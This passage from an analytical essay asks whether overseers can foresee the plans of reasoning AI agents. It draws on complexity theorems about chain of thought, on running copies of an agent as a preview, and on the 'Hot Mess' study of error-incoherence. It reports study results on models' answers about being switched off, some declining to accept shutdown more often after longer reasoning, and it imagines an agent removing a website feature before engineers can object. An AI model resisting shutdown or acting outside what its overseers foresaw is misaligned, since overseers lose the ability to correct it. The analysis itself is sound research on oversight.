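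But experience can't establish that a list is complete. Rathke (2026) proves in *Knowing that you do not know everything* that a rational agent can't know whether she knows everything, assuming that whatever she knows is true and that she knows what follows from it. If she knew of a gap in her knowledge, that knowledge would have to lie both inside the gap, because it is true, and inside what she already knows, which is impossible. Discovering a new possibility shows her that her list was incomplete, but not whether it is complete now. A discovery can even make the list seem less complete. Karni and Vierø give the example of the structure of DNA, which settled some questions and raised many others.

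### Narrow and rich domains

Completeness is easier to establish in a game, because the rules determine what can happen. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to an observer, to the extent that the observer can't search it for all the best strategies and can't place firm limits on what might happen in it. Chess on an ideal board is far too big to search, but its moves can only rearrange the pieces, so *Logical game* doesn't count it as rich. Real chess does count, because a player could bribe or drug the opponent. An overseer who wants to list plans is hindered by the size of the search, however, and by that standard even ideal chess is rich.

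Four systems show how the type of domain and the type of agent combine:

| | Narrow domain | Rich domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Noughts-and-crosses solver: the overseer can list every game | Deep Blue: the overseer can list single moves, but not whole lines of play |
| Self-directed agent | Reasoning model on Countdown: a program can list every answer within the rules | Research agent with tools: the overseer can list some approaches, but not all |

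Deep Blue's next move is undecided but not unforeseeable, since anyone can list the legal moves. But if each side has about twenty options at every turn, the next ten moves can go in about ten trillion ways, and no overseer could examine them all. Deep Blue had some flexibility in its search, exploring some lines more deeply than others by rules its programmers had written. But a program that searched every line to the same depth would also make plans its programmers couldn't foresee, provided it outplayed them, so unforeseeable plans don't require self-direction.

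An unexpected reasoning path isn't enough to make a plan unforeseeable, as the numbers game Countdown shows. With four numbers, there are at most 7,680 ways to choose the order, the three operations and the brackets, so a program can list every permitted answer, right or wrong. A reasoning model may take a path nobody expected, but if it keeps to the rules, its answer is on the list.

This holds only while the model can't act outside the game. Arbital describes a hypothetical noughts-and-crosses program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. More realistically, if the Countdown model could edit the program that marks its answers, its options would no longer be limited to the 7,680 expressions. Giving an agent tools can move it from a narrow domain to a rich one without changing how it chooses its computations.

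### What self-direction can add

Self-direction can change which region an agent searches, and how deeply, after the overseer has made its list. The four systems don't show how much self-direction adds within a rich domain, because Deep Blue and a research agent differ in almost every other respect too.

A later run on the unit distance problem best illustrates depth. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that coordinates many AI agents on mathematical research, here using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system used partial results, objections and failed attempts from earlier rounds to choose new directions. It independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. By the fifteenth round, it was choosing directions based on fourteen rounds of results that hadn't existed when the run began, although an overseer could have listed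 "try algebraic number theory" before the first round.

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof illustrates a change of region, since the model searched where specialists had stopped looking. It is weaker evidence for self-direction, because the AI runs consistently stayed in the same region, and that choice may have owed more to training than to anything the model found along the way. An overseer who had watched one run could have made a fair guess about where the model would search in the next. Similarly, anyone who had read OpenAI's solution could have listed the approach that Stellar Colosseum took, so a plan that nobody could have listed in April may be easy to list by June.

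The website agent's plans depend more on what it finds. The ten-check program can report only on its ten checks, but the agent might open an old configuration file and discover that the slow page is waiting for an advertising company's server. Removing the adverts then becomes a possible plan. The engineers could have read the same file, but to foresee this plan they would have needed to know in advance which of thousands of files to read.

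## Why an overseer cannot list the paths or shortcut them

Premise 4 is that an overseer cannot list an agent's reasoning paths in advance or work out their result with much less computation than the agent uses. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly a list of paths becomes too long. The claim about shortcuts is harder to establish and depends on theorems about what a language model can compute with and without a chain of thought.

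### Counting paths

Suppose an agent has divided its task into three subproblems. At each step it works on one of them, and it can stop at any point up to a limit of ten steps. There is one path with no steps, three with one step, nine with two, and so on:

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^10 = 88,573

A program could list all of these in a moment. But with 20 options at each step and a limit of 50 steps, there are about 10^65 paths, which no computer could list. These counts also leave out what the agent finds along the way. If each step in the small example can succeed or fail, the number of possible runs rises to about 73 million.

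An overseer who knows the agent's habits can ignore most of the paths. But even one who could guess each step correctly 90% of the time would predict an entire ten-step path only 35% of the time, and an entire fifty-step path about once in 200 runs.

Many paths can lead to the same plan, so the number of paths does not show how many plans are possible. Suppose that only the total effort spent on each subproblem matters. An agent that works on the first subproblem, then the second, then the first again ends up in the same state as one that spends two steps on the first and then one on the second. Each end state is then three whole numbers that add up to at most ten, which gives 286 possible end states. If the agent submits the solution it worked on most, these lead to only three plans. In the larger example, the same merging reduces 10^65 paths to about 1.6 × 10^17 end states, which is still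 too many to examine one by one.

Whether paths merge like this depends on whether the order of the steps matters. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks in which a list of instructions leads to one of 60 results. One task amounts to moving the minute hand of a clock. Moving it forward 10 minutes and then 25 has the same effect as moving it 25 and then 10, so only the number of moves of each kind matters.

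Another task amounts to rearranging five cups in a row, A B C D E. Instruction X moves the first cup to third place, and instruction Y moves the third cup to the end. X followed by Y gives B C D E A, while Y followed by X gives B D A E C. The task's instructions are the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which mathematicians call the group A5.

Order usually matters for only some of an agent's steps. The website agent learns the same facts whether it checks the disk or the database first, so those two paths merge. But if it restarts the server before checking what was in memory, it destroys evidence it would otherwise have seen. Paths also stay separate when an early result changes which steps the agent considers.

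Even when order matters, the cups can end up in only 60 arrangements, so an overseer could list them all. To predict which one will result, the overseer would need to follow the instructions or find a quicker way to the result.

### What one pass through a model can compute

To prove that no quicker way exists, researchers need a precise definition of a quick computation. For language models, they usually take one from the theory of circuits.

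A circuit is a network of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is, a NOT gate flips its input, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates at the same level can all work at once. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another.

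The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can, for example, multiply, divide and sort.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) compare with circuits in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A forward pass, the computation that produces one new token, goes through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, then transforms the result. All positions can do this at once, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Majority gates can do the counting that averaging requires, so a forward pass is a TC0 circuit. This assumes that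 the model stores each number with few binary digits, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length.

A chain of thought overcomes a transformer's fixed depth because each new token goes back into the model as input and adds another pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power this adds for chains of different lengths. In the table, n is the length of the input.

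| Length of chain | Steps if n = 1,000 | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly more |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

P, or polynomial time, is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length, up to a constant factor. A transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve every problem in P because each token can record one step of the computer's work, and the model can look back to find what was last written at a given place in the computer's memory. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention (the averaging step) and a small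 change to how the model rescales its numbers.

An overseer that reads the agent's task and predicts the answer in a single pass can thus solve only problems in TC0, while the agent may be working on any problem in P. If P is larger than TC0, as complexity theorists generally assume, this overseer must sometimes be wrong on some tasks.

### Slightly longer chains

An overseer might reason for a while too, though not as long as the agent. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that this isn't always enough. They write CoT(r(n)) for the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a number of chain steps proportional to r(n). They prove that for any ε above zero, and any reasonably regular r(n) that is at least n,

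CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and something more. For example, chains of length n^2.02 can solve some problems that chains of length n² can't.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Transformers and ordinary computers can simulate each other with a moderate slowdown, so the result extends to chains of thought, but at first only when the number of steps increases from r to r^9.

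Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding the input with meaningless symbols. Padding makes the input longer without making the problem harder, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. They use this to show that if raising the exponent by ε made no new problems solvable, then raising it by 2ε wouldn't either, nor by 4ε, and so on up to r^9, which contradicts the earlier result.

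The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity. But "slightly longer" refers to how fast the length grows with the input. A chain of length n^1.01 is twice as long as one of length n only when the input has more than 10^30 symbols, so the theorem doesn't cover the difference between 1,000 tokens and 1,100. No one yet knows whether smaller increases add power, or whether the same holds for chains shorter than the input.

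If an overseer's chain is shorter than the agent's, the theorem guarantees that for some problems the overseer will mispredict the agent's answer on at least some inputs. There may be few such inputs, and the problems may not be ones anybody wants solved.

### An imitator that is almost always wrong

He and colleagues address the first of these gaps with theorems about average accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it, where shallow means that the depth doesn't grow with the input. They prove three results that hold for every transformer, however its developers trained it:

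- Necessity: if someone replaces the chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, the model's accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- Depth: no shallow computation can write chains like those of a model whose accuracy is above the ceiling, even approximately.
- Locality: once the chain is finished, a shallow computation can get the answer from it, so all the step-by-step work is in the chain.

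The depth theorem bears most directly on foreseeing a path. Think of an overseer that looks briefly at the task and writes down the chain it expects. Its imitation error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitator and the real model give to any set of chains, averaged over tasks. An error of 0 means that the two write the same chains with the same probabilities, and an error of 1 means that they never write the same chain. The theorem is

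model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ imitation error

To see why, suppose the model has to answer from the imitator's chain instead of its own. Its accuracy can drop by at most the imitation error. But the imitator and the final pass that reads its chain together form a shallow circuit, so their accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

In the task with the five cups, the model reads a random list of n instructions and must give the final arrangement. A blind guess is right 1 time in 60, and for long lists no shallow circuit does noticeably better. A model that always gets the right answer therefore forces any shallow imitator to have an error of at least

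1 − 1/60 = 59/60

minus a term that shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer. If the model is right 80% of the time, the error is at least about 78%.

An imitator with an error of 59/60 might still predict a long stretch of the chain correctly, because a single wrong step makes it count as a different chain. Experiments by He and colleagues measured how long this stretch can be by training small transformers to follow the cups without writing a chain. A model with two layers followed about the first 8 instructions correctly and one with four layers about 30, however long the list was. A model with eight layers followed about 110. An overseer with limited depth can therefore foresee the beginning of a path without being able to foresee the end.

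Other small transformers, trained to write down the arrangement after every instruction, were always right on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced these written arrangements with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models that wrote down only every second arrangement, or fewer, also did no better than guessing.

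The researchers also gave open reasoning models the problem in ordinary language, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. Without a chain, no model they tested scored above 3%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no known ceiling, four open models were right 13% to 33% of the time when filler replaced their chains. An overseer that used the same model without a chain would have been wrong about most of the answers.

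### Why guessing is the best a shallow circuit can do

The claim that no shallow circuit does better than guessing on the cups needs its own proof, because a circuit could fail on a few unusual lists and still get most of them right. The proof disguises a list by inserting a random rearrangement, followed by its exact reverse, between each pair of neighbouring instructions. The two cancel out, but merging each with the instruction next to it makes the list look random. Adding another random rearrangement at each end makes the list completely random, and undoing those two afterwards gives the answer to the original list.

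Suppose a shallow circuit were right slightly more often than 1 time in 60 on random lists. Anyone could disguise a difficult list in many ways, give all the versions to copies of the circuit at once, and find the right answer from the pattern of outputs. A somewhat larger shallow circuit could carry out this procedure, so it would solve every list.

He and colleagues rule this out by assuming that TC0 doesn't contain all of NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Without it, the depth theorem still holds, but the 59/60 figure doesn't follow.

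One version needs no such assumption. If the model stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits, a single pass can't count reliably, so the researchers can use the simpler task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. On long strings, no shallow circuit of this weaker kind does noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time. A shallow imitator of a perfect model therefore has an error of at least about 1/2.

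Proving that no shortcut exists is hard in general, because the proof must rule out every possible method. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes this point about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails.

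In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But the proof doesn't supply a technique for separating the traditional classes, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For most tasks people give to agents, nobody can yet prove that an overseer has no shortcut.

### Overseers that the theorems don't exclude

The depth theorem applies only to overseers whose depth stays fixed as the task gets longer. If an overseer can reason for as long as the agent does, it can solve all the same problems, and sometimes it can finish sooner. Given 128 instructions for the cups, an overseer with enough helpers could have them combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the 64 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the answer in seven rounds. The helpers would still have to do 127 combinations in total, so this saves time but not work. This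 method also requires the whole list at the start, whereas the website agent doesn't know which file it will open next until it has read the current one.

A type of problem can be hard even when the cases an agent meets are easy. If all but three of the instructions leave the cups where they are, a shallow circuit can find the answer by picking out those three. He et al. prove that when nearly all lists are like this, the ceiling is close to 100%, although the same circuit would fail on other lists.

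An overseer can also narrow down the result without finding it. Suppose the instructions may also use odd numbers of swaps, so the cups can end up in any of 120 arrangements. A shallow circuit can count the instructions that use an odd number of swaps. Whether that count is odd or even rules out half of the arrangements, but the circuit can only guess among the other 60.

An overseer may also fail to find a shortcut that exists. In another task with 60 possible results, a shallow circuit can always compute the answer, but small transformers trained without a chain were right only a quarter of the time on long lists. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and did no better than chance on the rest.

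None of these theorems depends on the agent choosing its own steps. The chain that solves the cups problem is a fixed procedure that carries out the instructions in order, one per step. Its overseer knows which computations will happen but not their results. With a self-directed agent, the results also determine which computations come next, so an overseer that can't work out the results with little computation can't use them to shorten the list of paths either. The lack of a shortcut therefore matters more for a self-directed agent.

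### Yampolskiy's proof and the defied prediction

Yampolskiy argues in his proof of unpredictability that a person who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

Predicting a superintelligence's decisions lets a person decide as well as it does only if they can predict every decision. Someone who foresees that it will answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2 can give that answer too, but isn't its equal.

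The proof also assumes, questionably, that anyone who can make the same decisions as the system is as smart as the system. A person who spent thousands of years working through the system's program by hand would reach all its decisions, but few people would call that person as smart as the system. Counting speed as part of being smart would save the proof, which would then show that no person can predict all the system's decisions as quickly as the system makes them. This is close to premise 4, but it follows from the definition of superintelligence, not from how the system reasons. It applies equally to a superintelligence that follows a fixed procedure, and it doesn't apply to an agent less capable than its overseer.

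Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which means that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a certain output. The theorem applies to methods that must work for all programs, including those that never stop. An agent with a hard limit on the number of steps it takes always stops, so an overseer can find out what it does by letting it run.

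Another argument, from *Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012), concerns an agent that hears a prediction of what it will do and deliberately does something else. If the predictor allows for this reaction and announces a revised prediction, the agent can defy that one too. For example, the website agent might add memory if the engineers tell it that it will restart the server, but restart the server if they tell it that it will add memory.

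The engineers could avoid this by keeping their prediction to themselves. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth therefore also give a version in which the agent works out the prediction on its own:

1. Suppose that a program A can always predict whether any given program will output 0 or 1 on any given input.
2. Build a program R that takes the code of some program, uses A to predict what that program outputs when its input is its own code, and then outputs the opposite.
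3. Give R its own code as input. If A predicts that R will output 0, R outputs 1, and if A predicts 1, R outputs 0.

So on this input, A must either be wrong or never reach an answer. Alan Turing used the same kind of reasoning to show that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

From this, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that no algorithm can predict in general how an agent will behave. But R has to run the predictor to the end before it can do the opposite, so it needs more computation than the predictor. An agent can't do this if it has less computation available than its overseer or doesn't have the overseer's method.

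When one program does have a larger budget, this reasoning leads to the time hierarchy theorem. A program with enough time can run any program that has less time and then output the opposite, so it solves a problem that none of those programs can solve. Le and colleagues' result for chains of thought relies on the same idea. They borrowed the theorem from ordinary computers because it is unclear how one transformer could take another as input and simulate it.

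A fixed two-line program can defy a prediction it is shown by reading a 0 or a 1 and printing the other digit. Its overseer can still predict it by writing the prediction down where the program can't read it. Defying a prediction therefore doesn't support a special claim about self-directed agents.

### Running a copy first

Premise 4 still allows an overseer with no shortcut to run a copy of the agent on the same task and watch what it does.

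Previewing a chain of reasoning on a copy of the model doubles the computation, and everybody has to wait for the copy to finish. At 200 billion operations per token, a chain of 30,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10^15 operations, and the copy takes as many again. On the hardest problems, even the first run may take too much computation. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that chains of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, but note that running a large transformer that many times is probably impractical.

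Running one copy may also not reveal the plan the overseer most needs to know about. If the agent chooses that plan in 1% of runs, the overseer would have to run 299 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The copy and the agent can differ because of random sampling. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the forward pass itself is deterministic, so on the same text any difference starts with the software's random choice of a token. If the copy happens to begin with "2024" and the agent with "2021", they will name different British heads of state. (How much whole runs vary in practice is a matter for measurement.)

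The overseer can prevent this by having the software always pick the most probable token, or by giving both runs the same random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. For a proof or a calculation, the overseer can also skip the second run and use the copy's answer.

Tools are harder to deal with because the world can change between runs. The copy reads the website's error log at nine o'clock. When the agent reads it ten minutes later, the log contains new entries, some caused by the copy's own tests. Even with the same seed, the agent is now reading different text and may take a different path.

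The overseer could record every tool result the copy receives and give the agent the same results, but the agent would then be repairing the website based on its state at nine. If the agent gets live results instead, the preview stays accurate only while those results match the recording. The copy also needs a website to work on. It may never see the fault that the agent has to fix if it works on a duplicate without real visitors, but if it works on the real website, it may remove the feature before the engineers can object.

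## Whether longer reasoning makes behaviour less predictable

If agents become less predictable the more they reason, as Sutskever said, then results should vary more when the reasoning is longer. Several groups have tested this by running the same model on the same task many times. But variation between runs and unforeseeability can each occur without the other.

Suppose the website agent restarts the server in half of its runs and adds memory in the other half. Its choice between the two plans could hardly vary more, but the engineers have both on their list and can prepare for them. Now suppose it removes the feature in every run, a plan nobody had thought of. Its behaviour doesn't vary at all, but the first run still surprises the engineers. After that, they can add the plan to their list and predict every later run.

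An overseer can therefore count how often results differ to judge how unsure to be about the plans it has already listed. Someone has to look at what the agent did to find plans missing from that list.

### Bias and variance

Take a coding task with a single test, which the agent's code passes in a share p of its runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, and it splits into two parts:

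1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part, the squared bias, measures how far the agent's average result is from a pass. The second, the variance, measures how much single runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all the tests or questions divided by the total error across them. The table applies this to three agents that each take the same two tests many times, and gives averages over the two tests.

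| Agent | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes one test, never the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in half of its runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test in 90% of its runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the first fails in the same way every time. The third agent performs best and varies less than the second, yet it has the highest error-incoherence because this measure describes the kind of errors that remain, regardless of how many there are.

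On a multiple-choice question, the wrong answers can vary too. A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise always answers B has an error-incoherence of 40%. A model with the same accuracy that divides its mistakes evenly among B, C and D has an error-incoherence of 60%.

A consistent error can still be hard to foresee. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon and unreliable in the middle of a long span, and the user can't see where the pylons are. It gives the same answer to the same question every time, so repeated runs would show no variation. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the long ones make up 80% of the crossing. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the crossing. The model's average quality can improve without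 the user learning where it will fail.

### The Hot Mess study

The main study of reasoning length and variation is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether future AI failures will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or like industrial accidents, which would appear as variance. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. There were four kinds of task:

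- On the multiple-choice sets GPQA and MMLU, each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt.
- On SWE-bench Verified, agents tried to repair faults in real software, with 30 runs for each of 500 tasks.
- On questions about matters such as being switched off, the models answered 30 times, both with answer options and without.
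- On an artificial task, small models that the researchers had trained themselves imitated a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

For the multiple-choice questions, they prompted the commercial models for a probability for each option, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty. They split the error using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in their main figures, and got similar results using squared errors.

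Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and calculated error-incoherence for each group. In all the models, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, or with the number of actions in the coding tasks, although results on some safety questions were noisy. The relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models whatever their size, even though the larger ones gave more correct answers.

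In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between the two options in almost every sample, but an overseer could have listed both in advance. Most of the study measures this kind of variation. Even in the coding tasks, completely different repairs count as the same result if they pass the same tests. The open-ended safety questions come closer to measuring variety in plans. For these, the researchers used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the lists generally spread further apart as reasoning got longer.

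Error-incoherence also rose with every step of the artificial task, where the models had very little freedom. Each model repeatedly read its current position and predicted a move, for a number of steps that the researchers had set. The software always picked the most probable token, so the variance came from different starting points. Each small mistake changed the position the model used for its next prediction. Variation can therefore build up over many steps of a fixed procedure, without any self-direction.

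### When the model sets the length, and when the user does

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the main result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same question, splitting each question's answers at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Splitting the coding runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

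Raising the models' reasoning budgets on GPQA improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The change was far smaller than the gap between the longer and shorter halves.

Errors were more inconsistent when a model happened to reason for longer, but for most models they became slightly less inconsistent when a user asked for more reasoning. This may be because a user who raises the budget does so for every run, whether or not it is going well, while a model that chooses for itself is likely to keep going when something has gone wrong, for example when two of its calculations disagree. The same problem could then cause both the longer reasoning and the inconsistent errors, so neither the extra reasoning nor the model's freedom to choose is necessarily to blame.

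*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this explanation from logic puzzles. The shortest chains of thought tended to work through the constraints systematically, while the longest often tried one hypothesis after another and kept doubting deductions the model had already made. Accuracy fell with length more consistently when the models chose how long to reason than when the researchers asked for more reasoning. If a model's approach on a given run determines both how long it reasons and how reliable it is, then greater length is a sign of a poor approach rather than the cause of the errors.

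*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short, plausible argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a longer one could support any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Similarly, a model that went from always answering B when wrong to choosing between B, C and D would have higher error-incoherence but the same accuracy. Splitting the runs at the median can't rule this out. The example questions in the prompt also differed between runs, so they may account for some of the variation on GPQA.

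Neither comparison isolates the effect of self-direction, since a model with a larger budget still chooses what to think about and when to stop. A test would need to compare self-directed reasoning with a fixed procedure that used the same model and the same amount of computation.

Whatever the cause, an overseer has reason to be more wary of an unusually long run, but can't easily spot one in advance. The probes that predict reasoning length use the model's activations before it starts writing, and these are essentially the same in every run with the same prompt.

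### Other ways of changing the length

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced models to continue. Whenever a model tried to finish its chain of thought, they removed the marker that ends it and added the word "Wait". After each extension, they drew several final answers from the same chain and measured their entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) × log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a. The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers.

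On GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion parameters normally used 385 thinking tokens, and its answers had an entropy of 0.23. At 6,136 tokens the entropy was 2.79, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 16 answers if the logarithms are natural. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at around 16,000.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model. If a language model's typical answer is slightly off target, spreading its answers more widely at first makes more of them hit the target, but spreading them further makes most of them miss. On this account, the early gain in accuracy comes from randomness rather than better reasoning.

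This is the clearest evidence that more reasoning can cause more variation, but it only weakly supports the argument about self-direction, because the researchers made the model's answers more varied by taking away its choice of when to stop. They also made it reason far past the point where it would have finished, which an ordinary effort setting doesn't do.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash at ordinary effort settings, running each model ten times per setting on six benchmarks, which included arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing. Higher effort used more tokens but made no reliable difference to the scores or to how much they varied between runs. The study could have missed a modest change in that variation, because an estimate of spread from ten runs is typically wrong by about a quarter. The scores were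 also totals for a whole benchmark, so a model that gave different wrong answers on different runs would have looked stable.

An overseer might preview an agent's plan by running a copy at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. In another experiment, Potatmitis and colleagues tried temperature zero with GPT-4.1 Nano and three methods that guide a model through a problem in several steps. In most of the combinations they tested, scores varied about as much at zero as at a temperature of 0.7, and sometimes more.

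They didn't establish why. One possibility is that providers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. Another is randomness in the methods, one of which chooses between lines of reasoning partly by chance. The experiment used only one small model, but it suggests that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that a copy will behave like the agent, at least on a commercial service.

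Longer reasoning can also change which answer is most likely without making the answers more varied. Gema and colleagues asked models questions such as how they felt about being unplugged because a better assistant was available. With more reasoning, the share of Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% or 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Results on most of the other safety tests were flat or noisy.

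Sonnet 4's answers were split almost evenly with both short and longer reasoning. But an overseer who had tested the model only with short reasoning would have predicted the wrong majority answer for longer reasoning. Testing at each effort level would fix this, since both answers were already listed as possibilities. The answers are also only what the model wrote about being switched off, and it may act differently.

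The Hot Mess experiments date from the summer of 2025 (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), and stronger models have since replaced all the commercial models in them. The longest runs were the coding tasks, which were limited to 250 messages and one hour. An agent that works for a day has more time to build up small mistakes, but also more chances to notice and correct them, and these experiments can't show which matters more.

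### Why better reasoning might make answers more alike

When a question has one right answer, a better reasoner should give that answer more often, so its runs should agree more. Potatmitis and colleagues compared three pairs of models from the same families, such as GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The larger model in each pair scored higher and varied less. They also tested three search methods on the number puzzle Game of 24. When they replaced the model's estimates of how promising each partial solution was with correct ones, all three methods scored higher and their results varied less.

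The Hot Mess study supports this for easy questions, where the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence seemed to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors on those questions, but their bias fell faster than their variance. A model can become more consistent overall while its remaining errors become more incoherent, as with the agent that passed each test 90% of the time.

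Critics of the study objected that this makes the term misleading. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the study's definition, its errors would be almost entirely incoherent, but it would rarely be wrong and could pursue a goal very effectively. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and can't support conclusions about superintelligence.

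A reply from the study's side accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defended simple, measurable definitions and expects them to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Another critique, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. RobertM also did not dispute the result on length.

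Combining several runs can also reduce variation. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities from up to 32 of them at a time. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. For the agent that passes each test half the time, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.025 and leave the squared bias at 0.25. Error-incoherence would fall from 50% to about 9%.

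An agent can't average two different plans, such as restarting a server and rewriting the code. It can run several times and take a vote, but this makes its choice more predictable only if the runs tend to favour one plan. If 70% of runs favour one of two plans, a vote among eleven runs picks that plan about 92% of the time, whereas if both plans are equally likely, the vote is no more predictable than a single run.

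Voting has had mixed results. Ghosal and colleagues gave a small model about 16,000 thinking tokens per GSM8K problem. Dividing the tokens between separate chains and voting on the answer raised accuracy by 10.1% over normal thinking, whereas using them for one long chain extended with "Wait" lowered it by 11.8%. In ReasonBENCH, however, voting had the noisiest scores of ten methods tested with GPT-4.1 Nano.

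Hägele and colleagues add that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again. The website agent could generate several plans and take a vote among them before touching the server, but it couldn't remove the feature eleven times and keep the most common outcome. If the agent chose to remove the feature in 70% of its runs, voting would make it choose that plan more consistently, but the plan still wouldn't be on the engineers' list.

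## What an overseer can know without foreseeing the plan

The engineers may not need a list of the agent's plans. They want a fast website, no lost orders and no leaked customer data, and a plan they never thought of could achieve all three. Patients likewise agree to operations because of the result they expect, even though they can't predict the surgeon's movements. So an overseer might accept all four premises and still argue that the job doesn't require foreseeing plans.

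That reply needs a substitute for the list. The overseer could check the agent's results, rule out particular actions, hold someone liable for bad consequences, or read the agent's reasoning as the agent writes it.

### Checking the result

Vinge's Principle extends the point about Deep Blue's moves to every domain too complicated for perfect play. According to Arbital, it follows that an agent that builds another agent or rewrites its own code has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the new agent will observe, what internal state it will be in or what it will do. In the mathematical version of this rule, these unknowns may appear only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

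The engineers could follow the rule by having their software refuse any change to the live website that fails a set of tests. They would then know that

for every change c: if the agent makes c, then c has passed the tests

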